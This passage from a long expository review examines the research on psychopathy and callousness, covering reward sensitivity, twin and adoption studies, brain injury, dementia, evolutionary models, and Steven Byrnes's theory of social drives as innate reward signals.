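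The researchers also scanned 24 people who were waiting for a chance to win money. Activity in the right nucleus accumbens correlated at 0.63 with impulsive and antisocial traits. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.8. The traits did not predict the response to getting the money, so the difference seems to lie in anticipation. David Zald, one of the researchers, suggested in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Psychopaths' brains wired to seek rewards* that the attraction of a reward overwhelms concern about punishment.

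In the model of the man deciding whether to cheat his neighbour, a stronger reward response raises s, the gain. If the ordinary man's gain felt like 13 instead of 10, V would rise from −2 to +1 and he would cheat, even though he would care just as much about his neighbour and his future.

The findings in prisoners are less clear. *Neural correlates of reward and loss sensitivity in psychopathy* (Pujara, Motzkin and colleagues, 2013) compared 18 psychopathic prisoners with 23 others as they won and lost money. The ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded about equally in the two groups. The relationship between that response and PCL-R scores differed between the groups, but this is harder to interpret than a difference in the response itself. Korponay and colleagues (2017) scanned 124 prisoners and found that parts of the striatum were larger in men with more impulsive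 and antisocial traits.

Hosking, Kastman and colleagues (2017), in *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy*, came closer to measuring prudence. They scanned 49 prisoners choosing between a small sum of money now and a larger sum later, and estimated how much each man valued the options. In more psychopathic men, activity in the nucleus accumbens rose more steeply with value. That region also had a weaker connection with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which normally seems to regulate it. Men with weaker regulation had more convictions.

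However, a strong value signal doesn't have to make a man impatient. If he values the later sum highly, the signal could help him wait for it. To find out whether he neglects his future, researchers should estimate δ from his choices, using how much extra money he needs before he will wait. The link with convictions is more relevant to everyday conduct, but it can't show whether poor regulation led to crime or whether years of crime, drugs and prison affected the brain.

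### Regret without foresight

In *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (2016), Baskin-Sommers and Buckholtz studied how people use regret. They recruited 62 men who had gambled, abused drugs or committed crimes. In each round, a man chose one of two wheels. He could win or lose 70 or 210 points, with the probabilities marked on the wheels, according to IBTimes UK's *Psychopaths feel regret, they just can't use it to adapt their behaviour*. A man who won 70 might still be annoyed to find that the other wheel would have won him 210.

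Men with high psychopathy scores reported at least as much regret as the others, but they were less likely to use the information on the wheels to avoid choices they might regret. In *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (Harvard Gazette, 2017), Buckholtz said it was "almost like a blindness to future regret". How well a man avoided regret helped to predict whether and how often he had been incarcerated, but how much regret he felt did not.

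The men regretted losing points, not hurting anyone, though Vice's headline calls this remorse. Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds* notes that the scores came from a questionnaire instead of a diagnosis. Ignoring regret also isn't necessarily imprudent, because a player who always picks the wheel with the higher average will win the most in the long run, however often the other wheel would have given more points. The link with prison is better evidence that something goes wrong in these men's lives.

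### Which traits go with which problem

Much of the confusion comes from treating psychopathy as one thing. The table sorts the findings by trait, including two results from earlier sections.

| Finding | Callous or interpersonal traits | Impulsive and antisocial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Less generosity to others (Nero and colleagues) | Yes, for meanness | No |
| Poor executive function (Burghart and colleagues) | No | Yes |
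| Weak learned fear (*Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*) | Yes, mainly the affective facet | Less clearly |
| More presses that lose points (*Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*) | No sign that psychopathy added to the problem | Possibly |
| Stronger anticipation of rewards (Buckholtz and colleagues) | No, for fearless dominance | Yes |
| Anxiety (*Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*) | Lower with egocentric traits | Higher |

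Buckholtz's finding of no link with "fearless dominance" doesn't establish whether callous people anticipate rewards normally, because that measure reflects boldness and confidence more than lack of guilt. The anxiety results are mixed, because offenders with more callous traits reported more anxiety at the time of testing.

The problems that most resemble carelessness about one's own life, such as poor self-control and a strong attraction to rewards, occur mainly in people with impulsive and antisocial traits. Weak fear may be more common in callous people. Newman also linked the attention problem to Factor 1 scores, so it isn't limited to impulsive people.

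### Are psychopaths as careless of themselves as of others?

Some philosophers think that neglecting other people and neglecting oneself have a common source. Gary Watson, in *Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits* (2013), points out that psychopaths seem careless of themselves as well as of others, in spite of their reputation for selfishness. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that psychopaths don't really understand what it is to have an end, or what reasons an end gives them. A general version of the argument runs like this:

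1. Psychopathic people neglect other people's interests.
2. They also neglect their own later interests, even when they know what will happen.
3. In both cases a person has to act on an interest that he doesn't feel at the moment, whether it is someone else's pain or his own next year.
4. So the best explanation is that psychopathic people lack a general capacity to be moved by reasons, and not a separate social motive.

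If this is right, w and δ in the cheating model aren't independent. The same fault would make both low, and someone who recovered the capacity to respond to reasons would start to care about others without acquiring any new motive. That would be a serious problem for the argument about values, since responding to reasons seems to be part of intelligence.

Step 2 is less secure than it looks, because researchers who select people for psychopathy also select them for imprudence. People can score up to 10 points on the lifestyle facet of the PCL-R, which covers traits such as irresponsibility. A man with none of these traits could reach the cut-off of 30 only by scoring the maximum of 2 on every other item, including juvenile delinquency and revocation of conditional release. A high-scoring group will therefore be both callous and imprudent on average, even if the two traits have no causes in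 common.

Heidi Maibom proposes a more modest explanation based on attention. A man who fixes on a goal may lose sight of the victim's welfare, the law and the moral rules together. In the model, a would then multiply the penalty as well as the neighbour's loss. With a = 0.2, the ordinary man would get V = 10 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 7.6 and cheat, though he would care about both if he thought of them. Maibom is wary of Kennett's conclusion because psychopathic people don't make bad decisions in every area.

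Her explanation fits Newman's experiments, in which fear returned as soon as the threat became part of the task. If it also explained callousness, concern for others should return when the task draws attention to them. But meaner people gave less even in the social discounting study, where each choice named the recipient. Narrow attention may explain some of the harm psychopathic people do on impulse, but it doesn't seem to explain these choices.

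### People who are callous but prudent

The obvious reply to Watson and Kennett is that some callous people look after themselves very well. A shrewd egoist gives little weight to others but plans carefully for his own old age. If such a person exists, he can be moved by reasons that concern his future, so he doesn't lack the general capacity. The "successful" psychopaths described earlier are possible examples, but they are few, and staying out of prison takes luck as well as prudence. *The risks of unconcern*, a review of the harms of having too little fear, notes that many people with primary psychopathic traits are presumably law-abiding.

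The evidence on separate facets is a better reply because it doesn't require a perfect egoist. If callous people had a general incapacity, they should be imprudent whether or not they were impulsive. But meanness predicted low generosity when Nero and colleagues held disinhibition constant, and callous traits weren't associated with poor executive function. Violent offenders, like other people, also shared more when they expected to meet a partner again, so they responded to a self-interested reason to be generous.

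Kennett could answer that a shrewd egoist is just following his strongest desire, for money or safety, rather than responding to reasons. That would reconcile her view with these findings. But if careful planning doesn't count as being moved by reasons, reckless conduct can't be evidence that someone lacks the capacity to be moved by them.

The social deficit may still be part of a wider emotional problem. Callous people may learn fear poorly, and in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, people with more psychopathic traits needed less money to accept shocks, whether the shocks went to themselves or to a stranger. Someone who responds weakly to bad outcomes in general, as in Blair's later theory, could be both hard to frighten and slow to sympathise. But he could still value his future, and save for retirement without dreading poverty.

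Researchers could test this more directly by recruiting people who are callous but not impulsive and having them choose, with real money, between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and then between money for themselves and money for somebody else. If Watson's and Kennett's explanation is right, they would be unusually impatient as well as ungenerous. If they waited as long as anyone else but still kept the money for themselves, they would lack concern for other people but not for their own future.

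## Genes, early childhood and brain injury

Experiments on adults can show how much people care about others, but not how they came to care. Researchers have studied twins, adopted children, toddlers and people with brain damage to find out whether sympathy has causes of its own.

### Twin studies

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. This lets researchers divide the variation in a trait into three parts. A comes from genetic differences, C from surroundings that make twins alike, such as family income, and E from whatever makes twins differ, including errors of measurement. The correlation between identical twins should be A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins A/2 + C. Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives

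A = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

A is the trait's heritability. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) used mothers' ratings of two groups of twins. Among 598 pairs from poorer American neighbourhoods, the correlations were 0.46 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, so the formula gives a heritability of 0.52. Among 6,743 pairs of British seven-year-olds, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.37, which gives 0.56. Fuller statistical models gave similar figures, and growing up in the same home explained little or none of the differences between children.

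An earlier study by Essi Viding and colleagues, *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), focused on the most callous children, using teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* gives the study's heritabilities as 0.67 for very high callous-unemotional traits, 0.81 for antisocial behaviour in children who also had those traits, and 0.30 for antisocial behaviour in children who didn't. The last two figures suggest that callous children misbehave for different reasons from other badly behaved children. But the margins of error for those figures run from 0.50 to 1.12 and from −0.10 to 0.70, and a rough calculation from them puts the difference at the edge of statistical significance.

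Genes also affect how callousness changes. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, followed 8,958 twin pairs from age 7 to 16. Genes explained 76.5 per cent of the variation in children's starting levels and 43.6 per cent of the variation in how those levels later rose or fell, and the genetic influences on each were mostly different. Scores at 7 and 16 correlated at only 0.31. Some of the change is noise from a seven-item questionnaire, but many callous seven-year-olds evidently don't become callous teenagers.

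Anxious and calm children may become callous in different ways, as the distinction between primary and secondary psychopathy implies. Tomlinson and colleagues found that in both countries, the more anxious children were, the more their callousness depended on experiences that twins didn't share. They also reported that genetic influence fell as anxiety rose in the British sample, but that result reversed in a fuller model. They set the fuller model aside as unstable and said it didn't fit significantly better, although their fit statistics favour it by a wide margin. There is therefore good evidence that experience matters more in anxious children, but only weak evidence that genes matter less.

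### What heritability leaves open

Heritability describes differences between people, not how a trait comes about. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, but most people with fewer have lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. A high heritability for callousness doesn't show that genes build a mechanism for sympathy. They might make a child fearless, or so difficult that his parents stop being affectionate, and either might lead to callousness.

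The twin method also assumes that the surroundings that affect the trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. A mother who thinks of her identical twins as alike may also rate them alike. In *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children*, Viding, Price and colleagues (2013) avoided these problems by checking whether unrelated children with more similar DNA also had more similar scores. This method gave a heritability near zero, while the twin method gave a high figure for the same children. The DNA method detects only the combined effects of common genetic variants, so rare variants or particular combinations of genes could explain the gap. The sample of about 2,900 children was also small for this purpose. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat the twin figures as precise.

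For the argument about values, it matters more whether the genes that affect callousness also affect intelligence. Among adults, the affective facet of psychopathy correlates with IQ at −0.16. Suppose genes produce all of that correlation, and the heritabilities of callousness and intelligence are 0.55 and 0.5. The correlation between the two sets of genetic influences would then be about −0.3, so they would share about 9 per cent of their variation. The overlap could be larger only if environmental influences tended to raise or lower callousness and intelligence together, which would hide some of it. On these figures, most of the inherited difference between callous and sympathetic people is unrelated to intelligence.

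*Conduct problems and callous‐unemotional traits in pre‐schoolers*, a study of 4,275 children in Brazil, found that four-year-olds with higher callous-unemotional traits did worse in several areas of development, including language and movement. Nearly a third of the children were classed as having elevated traits, so this is mostly evidence about mild callousness. It suggests that some children who seem not to care are behind in their development generally.

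### Adopted children

Adoption separates the parents who supply the genes from the parents who bring up the child. The Early Growth and Development Study followed 561 American children who typically joined their adoptive families two days after birth. The researchers asked the birth mothers about their own antisocial behaviour, including serious crimes. When the children were 18 months old, they filmed many of the adoptive mothers during a three-minute clean-up task and counted remarks such as "good job". Nine months later, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional behaviour.

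In an analysis published in 2016, adopted children were more callous if their birth mothers reported more severe antisocial behaviour, although those mothers hadn't raised them. The standardised effect was small, at 0.16. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous, by a similar amount. The birth mother's behaviour had an effect of 0.24 when the adoptive mother gave little praise, but only 0.01 when she gave a lot. Warm parenting, or at least praise, seemed to cancel the inherited risk.

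An adoption study can't rule out every effect of pregnancy, though the researchers controlled for complications and drug use. The adoptive mothers who gave the praise also rated the children, and a mother who praises readily may rate generously. The effect of praise remained after controlling for the children's behaviour at 18 months, so generous rating is less likely to be the whole explanation. The families were also unusually well off.

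Studies of identical twins give some further evidence about parenting. *Annual Research Review*, a 2025 review of early conduct problems, describes a study in which the twin who received harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous. The twin who received less warmth was more callous but not more aggressive. Genes can't explain these differences, but a callous child's behavior may provoke harshness and reduce the affection he receives. In 2009 Viding and colleagues found that harsh discipline at age 7 predicted which twin would have more conduct problems at 12, but not which would be more callous. Warmth therefore seems more likely than harsh treatment to affect sympathy in particular.

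### Low fear and little pleasure in affection

Genes may affect sympathy indirectly, through a baby's temperament. In the Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, a child who feels little fear learns less from punishment and from other people's anger or distress, and a child who gets little pleasure from closeness has fewer affectionate exchanges in which to learn to care. The model predicts that callousness is most likely when a child has both traits.

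Only the second characteristic involves a social motive, so the model only partly supports the argument about values. Affiliation here means enjoying affection and bonding, which callous adults seem to value less. It does not mean liking parties, a liking they mostly share with everyone else.

Some of the best support comes from the adopted children. Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2016) report in *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour* that fearless birth mothers tended to have children who approached a scary toy dragon at 18 months, and that these children were more callous at 27 months. Fearlessness did not predict callousness when adoptive mothers gave a lot of praise. Birth mothers who described themselves as less warm and sociable also had more callous children, but their children weren't measurably less affectionate at 18 months. Callousness therefore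 seems partly inherited, and fearlessness is the only route of inheritance the researchers could trace.

Waller, Wagner and colleagues (2019), in *Fearlessness and low social affiliation as unique developmental precursors of callous-unemotional behaviors*, observed 620 children at age 3. Low fear and low affiliation each predicted a rise in callous behaviour by age 5, but not a rise in defiance. Bedford, Pickles and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced Face Preference in Infancy*, found that babies who showed less preference for following a face over a ball at five weeks had more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. Five-week-olds are very unlikely to have become interested in faces through reasoning, so if the result holds up, some of what leads to concern for others begins before children can think much.

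Longer studies have given the model less support. *Identifying prospective temperament predictors of callous-unemotional traits using machine learning* (Broussard, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) used 39 measures of temperament, taken between 6 months and 4 years, to predict callousness at age 7 in 978 American children. At the earlier ages, an experimenter wore increasingly frightening masks while researchers recorded the children's reactions. Together, the measures explained 2 per cent of the variation in callousness. Low affiliation had a small effect (−0.14) that was specific to callousness, and low fear had no effect. Poor persistence was among the strongest predictors, perhaps because the callousness questionnaire also includes a question about whether the child cares about schoolwork.

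In the same group of families, stress hormones, violence between parents, poverty and a lack of stimulating toys and activities explained somewhat more, at 7.3 per cent (Huth, Vogel and colleagues, 2026, *Using Machine Learning to Identify Infant and Child Environmental and Biological Predictors*). Violent or neglectful parents may also pass on genes for callousness, so the home may not account for all of this.

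Fearfulness isn't always related to risk in the expected direction either. *Heterogeneity in Callous-Unemotional Traits* followed 161 children whose mothers had used drugs during pregnancy, and the group at moderate risk had been the most fearful as toddlers. In *Social Affiliation and Attention to Angry Faces in Children*, Christou, Fanti and colleagues (2025) found no overall correlation between how much 153 Cypriot children wanted closeness and how long they looked at the eyes and mouths of emotional faces. They reported a connection that depended on how sensitive the parents were, but they contradict themselves about its direction. In the abstract, they attribute longer looking at angry mouths to children low in affiliation, but in the results section they attribute it to children high in affiliation. They also didn't measure callousness.

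On balance, low affiliation has been a more reliable early sign of callousness than low fear, but neither predicts it well over several years. This may be because brief ratings by visitors miss most of a toddler's temperament, or because the model describes only one of many routes to callousness.

### A man who lost his judgment

Brain injury, unlike psychopathy, can impair a mind that had already developed normally. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant, husband, father and church elder. At 35 he had a tumour removed that was pressing on his frontal lobes. The operation left him with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

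His IQ remained well above average, and he did well on memory tests and standard tests of frontal lobe damage. But he went into business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt, lost a series of jobs, divorced, remarried against advice and divorced again. He could spend hours trying to choose a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and atmosphere without reaching a decision.

He still knew how people ought to behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested him in 1991, he could think of sensible responses to social problems and predict their consequences, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level. The philosopher Adina Roskies has used patients like him in an argument about whether moral judgments have to motivate people.

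In 1990 Damasio and colleagues showed disturbing pictures to EVR and other patients with similar damage. The patients hardly sweated when they just looked at the pictures, but they did sweat when they had to describe what they saw. This resembles Meffert's finding that psychopathic men's brains responded more normally when the men tried to empathise.

Damasio called the condition acquired sociopathy, and it does resemble psychopathy in some ways. In 2009 Ian Krajbich and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage gave away less money than other people in economic games and were less trustworthy when someone relied on them. But EVR didn't manipulate or attack people to get what he wanted, and he harmed himself at least as much as he harmed anyone else.

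Such patients also choose badly when nobody else is involved. In a card game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced in 1994, some decks pay well at first but lose money overall. Most players learn to avoid them, while patients with ventromedial damage keep going back. The injury therefore seems to weaken concern for one's own future as well as concern for others. EVR's case helps the argument about values by showing that a high IQ and good moral knowledge aren't enough for decent conduct. But it is poor evidence for a part of the brain devoted to caring about other people, and it fits better with Watson's idea that imprudence and callousness have a common source.

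### Damage in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally. Both lied, stole, attacked people and neglected their own children, apparently without guilt. Their general mental abilities were broadly normal.

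Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about morality. When they considered dilemmas, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as young children often do. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the damage had prevented them from learning social and moral rules properly, whereas EVR had learned them before his operation.

Two cases can't establish this, but Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues tested more patients in 2014. Those with ventromedial damage from childhood were more willing than others to approve of breaking rules or hurting people for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults rejected such acts, as most people do. A group with psychopathy answered like the patients injured in childhood, despite evidence that psychopathic people usually judge ordinary wrongs as other people do. This may be because the questions were about selfish gain, and a person can know that others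 condemn an act and still endorse it.

If the contrast between early and late brain damage is real, people need some emotional response to acquire moral understanding but can keep that understanding after losing the response. An adult with good moral knowledge but weak sympathy may have had enough sympathy as a child to learn morality, so his case wouldn't show that he could have learned it without any.

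### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, often starting in late middle age. Its behavioural form can make a considerate person rude, cold and reckless before their memory fails. In 2015 Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues found a record of criminal behaviour in 37 per cent of 171 patients with this form, compared with 8 per cent of 545 patients with Alzheimer's disease.

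Mario Mendez and colleagues had found a similar contrast in 2005. Sixteen of their 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia had committed sociopathic acts, such as assaults or unwanted sexual advances, compared with 2 of 28 with Alzheimer's. The offenders knew that what they had done was wrong and said they were sorry, but they did nothing about it and didn't seem troubled by the consequences.

Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's together are perhaps the closest brain disease comes to a double dissociation between sympathy and reasoning. Many people with Alzheimer's stay affectionate while their memory and reasoning decline, whereas people with early frontotemporal dementia often lose affection while their memory and reasoning hold up. But people with early frontotemporal dementia rarely lose only sympathy. They may also overeat, repeat pointless actions, and lose interest in their work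 and hobbies. Because the disease takes away so many motives together, it can show that they depend on different brain tissue from memory, but not that social motives are separate from other motives.

The table compares the usual pattern in each group with psychopathy.

| Group | Earlier conduct | Moral judgment | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage in adulthood | Normal | Mostly normal | Reckless decisions, often against the patient's own interests |
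| Prefrontal damage in infancy | Too young to tell | Self-centred | Lying, theft and assault, with little planning |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Usually normal | Often knows the act was wrong | Impulsive offences |
| Psychopathy | Often callous since childhood | Mostly normal for ordinary wrongs | Impulsive and planned, including harm for gain |

### The need for company in mice

Searching directly for a social circuit requires experiments that nobody could do on people, but Ding Liu and colleagues reported such experiments on mice in *Nature* in 2025. Mice that have spent several days alone seek out other mice more than usual, much as a hungry animal eats more. The researchers found one group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region that also controls hunger and thirst, that was active while a mouse was alone and promoted the search for company. Another group became active when the mouse met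 other mice again and helped to end the search.

Touch mattered most. Mice that could see, hear and smell their companions through a divider, but not touch them, still behaved as if they had been alone. So at least one mammal has a social motive that has its own cells and its own kind of satisfaction, and that doesn't depend on the animal working out that company is useful.

People have a hypothalamus too, and probably some version of these cells, but Liu's experiments were about the need for company. A mouse can want contact without caring how the other mouse feels, and wanting contact and caring seemed to vary separately in the mice with parts of the Williams syndrome deletion. Callous people often enjoy company, so a fault in these cells seems unlikely to explain psychopathy. Finding a separate circuit for one social motive makes it more plausible that others have their own circuits, but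 we would still need separate evidence of one for sympathy.

### Sociopathy as an evolved strategy

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that sociopathy gives an evolutionary advantage as long as it stays rare. A cheat does well among trusting people, but as cheats multiply, they meet one another more often and everyone else becomes suspicious. This could explain why evolution hasn't made everyone sympathetic, even if sympathy is useful and partly inherited.

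This could work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose that when a share x of a population are cheats, an honest person leaves 10 − 5x descendants in the long run and a cheat leaves 12 − 45x.

| Share of cheats | Honest person's descendants | Cheat's descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | 11.55 |
| 5% | 9.75 | 9.75 |
| 10% | 9.50 | 7.50 |

When cheats make up less than 5 per cent of the population, they do better and their share grows. Above 5 per cent their share shrinks, so it settles at that level. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Mealey thought that it maintained a genetic type, the primary sociopath, while secondary sociopaths turned to cheating in response to a bad environment. Tomlinson's results on anxious children fit a division of this kind, but they would also fit any other theory with two routes to sociopathy, one more strongly inherited than the other.

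*Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy* (Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues, 1997) collects several objections. Scott Stoltenberg argued that heritability estimates mean nothing when genes and environment interact, and that Mealey herself cited nine studies in which they did. The adoption study is another example, since the inherited risk almost vanished when mothers gave a lot of praise. But his claim is too strong, because the risk was real in the other families. The interaction only rules out a single heritability estimate that holds in every environment. A more serious problem is that heritability can't show that a trait is an adaptation, since many harmful conditions are heritable too.

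Another gap in the model is that its balance would be the same whether 5 per cent of people always cheated or everyone cheated 5 per cent of the time. Mealey's explanation requires a distinct type of person who always cheats, but most evidence suggests that psychopathic traits vary by degree. She also needs evidence that such people left about as many descendants as others over many generations. Even that wouldn't settle whether they are ill, because a condition can help someone reproduce and still be a disorder, as the psychiatrist Dan Stein pointed out in the same commentary.

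Mealey thought that sociopaths understood other people in a purely instrumental way, from general rules and without empathy. Joseph Hernandez Cruz, a philosopher, replied that a manipulator has to foresee other people's anger and desire for revenge, so his understanding of them must be fairly good. He suggested that sociopaths are bad at simulation, meaning that they can't imagine themselves in another person's place and let their own mind produce the feeling. If so, they lack a way of understanding people rather than a motive. But Meffert's experiment suggests that many psychopathic men can simulate a feeling when asked to.

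## A model of social drives as separate reward signals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who taught himself neuroscience, thinks evolution built circuits into the brain that make other people's feelings pleasant or unpleasant to us. If he is right, sympathy is separate from intelligence in much the same way as hunger is. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he tries to explain how these circuits could work.

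### How a brain could find other people's feelings rewarding

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out almost blank, and learns a model of the world from experience. The other is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify the circuits in detail. These circuits produce rewards. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger and making food more rewarding.

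It is hard to see how the two parts could exchange information about people. Suppose an acquaintance named Rita says something about politics that implies you are stupid, and it stings. Your ideas of Rita, politics and stupidity are patterns of activity that your brain formed during your lifetime. Your genes can't equip the hypothalamus to recognize the pattern that means "Rita thinks I'm stupid", because they contain no information about Rita. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, part of a series he began in 2022.

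His proposed solution works roughly like this:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other simple signs of a person. They switch on a signal that means you are thinking about somebody.
2. The brain learns to predict this signal, so the signal also comes on when you merely think of someone. People who fear spiders get nervous in a similar way when they hear that there is one behind them.
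3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body. Any feeling represented in the cortex at that moment is probably one that you associate with the other person.
4. Other cells have already learned from your own experience which patterns go with pleasure or pain. They respond to the pattern for the other person's feeling and pass the result to the innate circuits.

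This simulation is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It isn't the same as empathy, because envying someone's happiness requires registering it too. It also differs from the slow, deliberate effort Meffert asked of her participants.

The reward depends on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. Byrnes names the four combinations in *Social drives 1* (2025).

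| How you see the person | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

All four social drives come from one circuit. People react most strongly to someone who looks them in the eye or calls their name, and that person is usually thinking about them at the time. A circuit that rewards you for a friend's pleasure will therefore often reward you when she is pleased with you. In this model, sympathy and the wish for approval are separate from hunger but not fully separate from each other.

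Byrnes's opponent in the online discussion thought that people learn to seek status. Byrnes replies that children want admiration from a very young age, and that adults want it even when it is useless. He would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could help him more. A learned habit might also persist after it stopped being useful, but Byrnes thinks the brain soon unlearns a desire that no longer leads to reward. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly this happens, which he doesn't measure.

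Sympathy reward doesn't always lead to kindness, because a person upset by a friend's suffering can relieve that feeling either by helping or by looking away. Byrnes thinks approval reward is part of why people don't always look away, since they enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion.

### Low arousal as a cause of sociopathy

Arousal here means a brief surge of alertness when a person notices something important. Byrnes thinks it multiplies the social rewards, which would explain why a boss's frown matters more than a neighbour's. In his theory of sociopathy, some people are born with low arousal, so all their social rewards are faint, while hunger and most other drives have their usual strength.

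He gives no equation, but the idea amounts to

R = f · A · x

where R is the social reward, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, A is arousal, and x is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. Suppose a man wants the last piece of cake, which a friend was hoping to have. The numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary arousal (A = 1) | Low arousal (A = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of eating the cake | +4 | +4 |
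| Friend's disappointment (x = −3) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Friend's annoyance with him (x = −4) | −4 | −0.8 |
| Total | −3 | +2.6 |

The ordinary man leaves the cake and the other man takes it, although they enjoy cake equally and understand equally well how the friend will feel. In this model, the weight on others, w, is f times A, so it can change from one person or moment to the next.

Byrnes is very confident of the division between learned and innate parts of the brain, and fairly confident about the brief simulations, but he describes his account of the specific social circuits as "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the cells that would represent friend and enemy. He also thinks, with low confidence, that antisocial personality disorder covers two groups, one with low arousal and one with what is basically an anger disorder. This resembles the distinction between primary and secondary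 psychopathy, and his theory is about the primary kind.

### Pity and admiration

Byrnes's main behavioural evidence is the "pity play", which he takes from the psychologist Martha Stout. Sociopaths supposedly use pity to get favours much more often than other people do. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes argues that most people avoid this tactic because being pitied means not being admired, and that a person with little or no approval reward lacks this reason to avoid it. He has since disowned most of that essay, but he makes the same argument in his later work on approval reward.

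The argument is ingenious, but it rests on an impression of how sociopaths behave. Raters use manipulativeness to identify psychopathy, so we should expect people with high scores to use every manipulative tactic more often, including flattery and boasting. Someone who loves admiration might also accept some pity to get a loan. It would be better evidence if psychopathic people would look pathetic in front of strangers for much less money than other people, but wanted the same amount as others to do something equally unpleasant in private.

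Research on social rewards is a problem for the theory. Foulkes and colleagues found that callous people enjoy admiration about as much as others do, and that charming, manipulative people may enjoy it slightly more. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) also found, in two studies with 591 people, that those high in dark triad traits generally wanted status. However, the dark triad includes narcissism, and people can want status for the money or power it brings.

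Byrnes has a partial answer. He imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people across the room but does react when someone looks her in the eye. She would get much more practice at enjoying approval than at feeling sympathy. Suppose the sight of a stranger in trouble normally produces an arousal of 2, praise from a friend produces 6, and anything below 0.5 has no effect. Someone with a fifth of the usual arousal would get 0.4 from the stranger, which is too little to have an effect, and 1.2 from the praise, which is enough. In a footnote, Byrnes predicts that people with low arousal will care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

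A threshold like this would also help explain the results on social distance. Nero and colleagues found that the gap between the high-psychopathy group and the controls was proportionally much larger for strangers than for the person closest to them. If low arousal multiplied every social reward by the same number, the proportional gap would be the same at every social distance. With a threshold, rewards involving strangers would be the first to fall below it. But praise would still have only a fifth of its usual value, so the threshold can't explain why callous people report enjoying it a normal amount.

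Some people who seem callous want approval very much. A reader told Byrnes that she had almost no guilt or concern for others but had always been extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. He replied that low arousal didn't fit her at all. He guessed that she felt guilt without noticing it, or that other people's suffering had been so painful that she had learned to shut it out. Either is possible, but if high and low arousal can both lead to apparent callousness, callousness alone can't support the theory. Researchers would need to measure arousal first, then use it to predict who enjoys praise.

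### The wish to be feared

Byrnes also proposes a drive to feel feared. A separate circuit would make other people's fear or submission rewarding, and lead people to seek dominance just as approval reward leads them to seek prestige. Byrnes thinks arousal multiplies this reward too, so a person with low arousal should care less about being feared. The drive would therefore not explain why people with psychopathic traits place more value on power.

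Enjoyment of cruelty raises the same difficulty. If f is −1, an enemy's disappointment of −3 is worth +3 to the ordinary man and only +0.6 to the man with low arousal. Callous people should therefore get less pleasure from other people's suffering, yet they report getting more. Byrnes has suggested that psychopaths are cruel partly to relieve constant boredom, which is another effect of low arousal. This fits Patric Gagne's account of apathy that built up into pressure until she did something wrong. But the theory doesn't explain why hurting people would relieve boredom better than other activities, such as driving fast.

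### Whether arousal really is low

Psychopathic people tend to sweat less than others, although studies disagree and the findings for heart rate are weaker. Most of these measurements are a poor test of Byrnes's theory, which concerns a surge in arousal that can rise and fall within half a second. Resting heart rate reflects a person's general level of arousal, and sweating is too slow to follow the surge. Pupil size changes within about a second, so researchers could compare how much people's pupils widen when they see a friend's face, a stranger's face and a picture of food.

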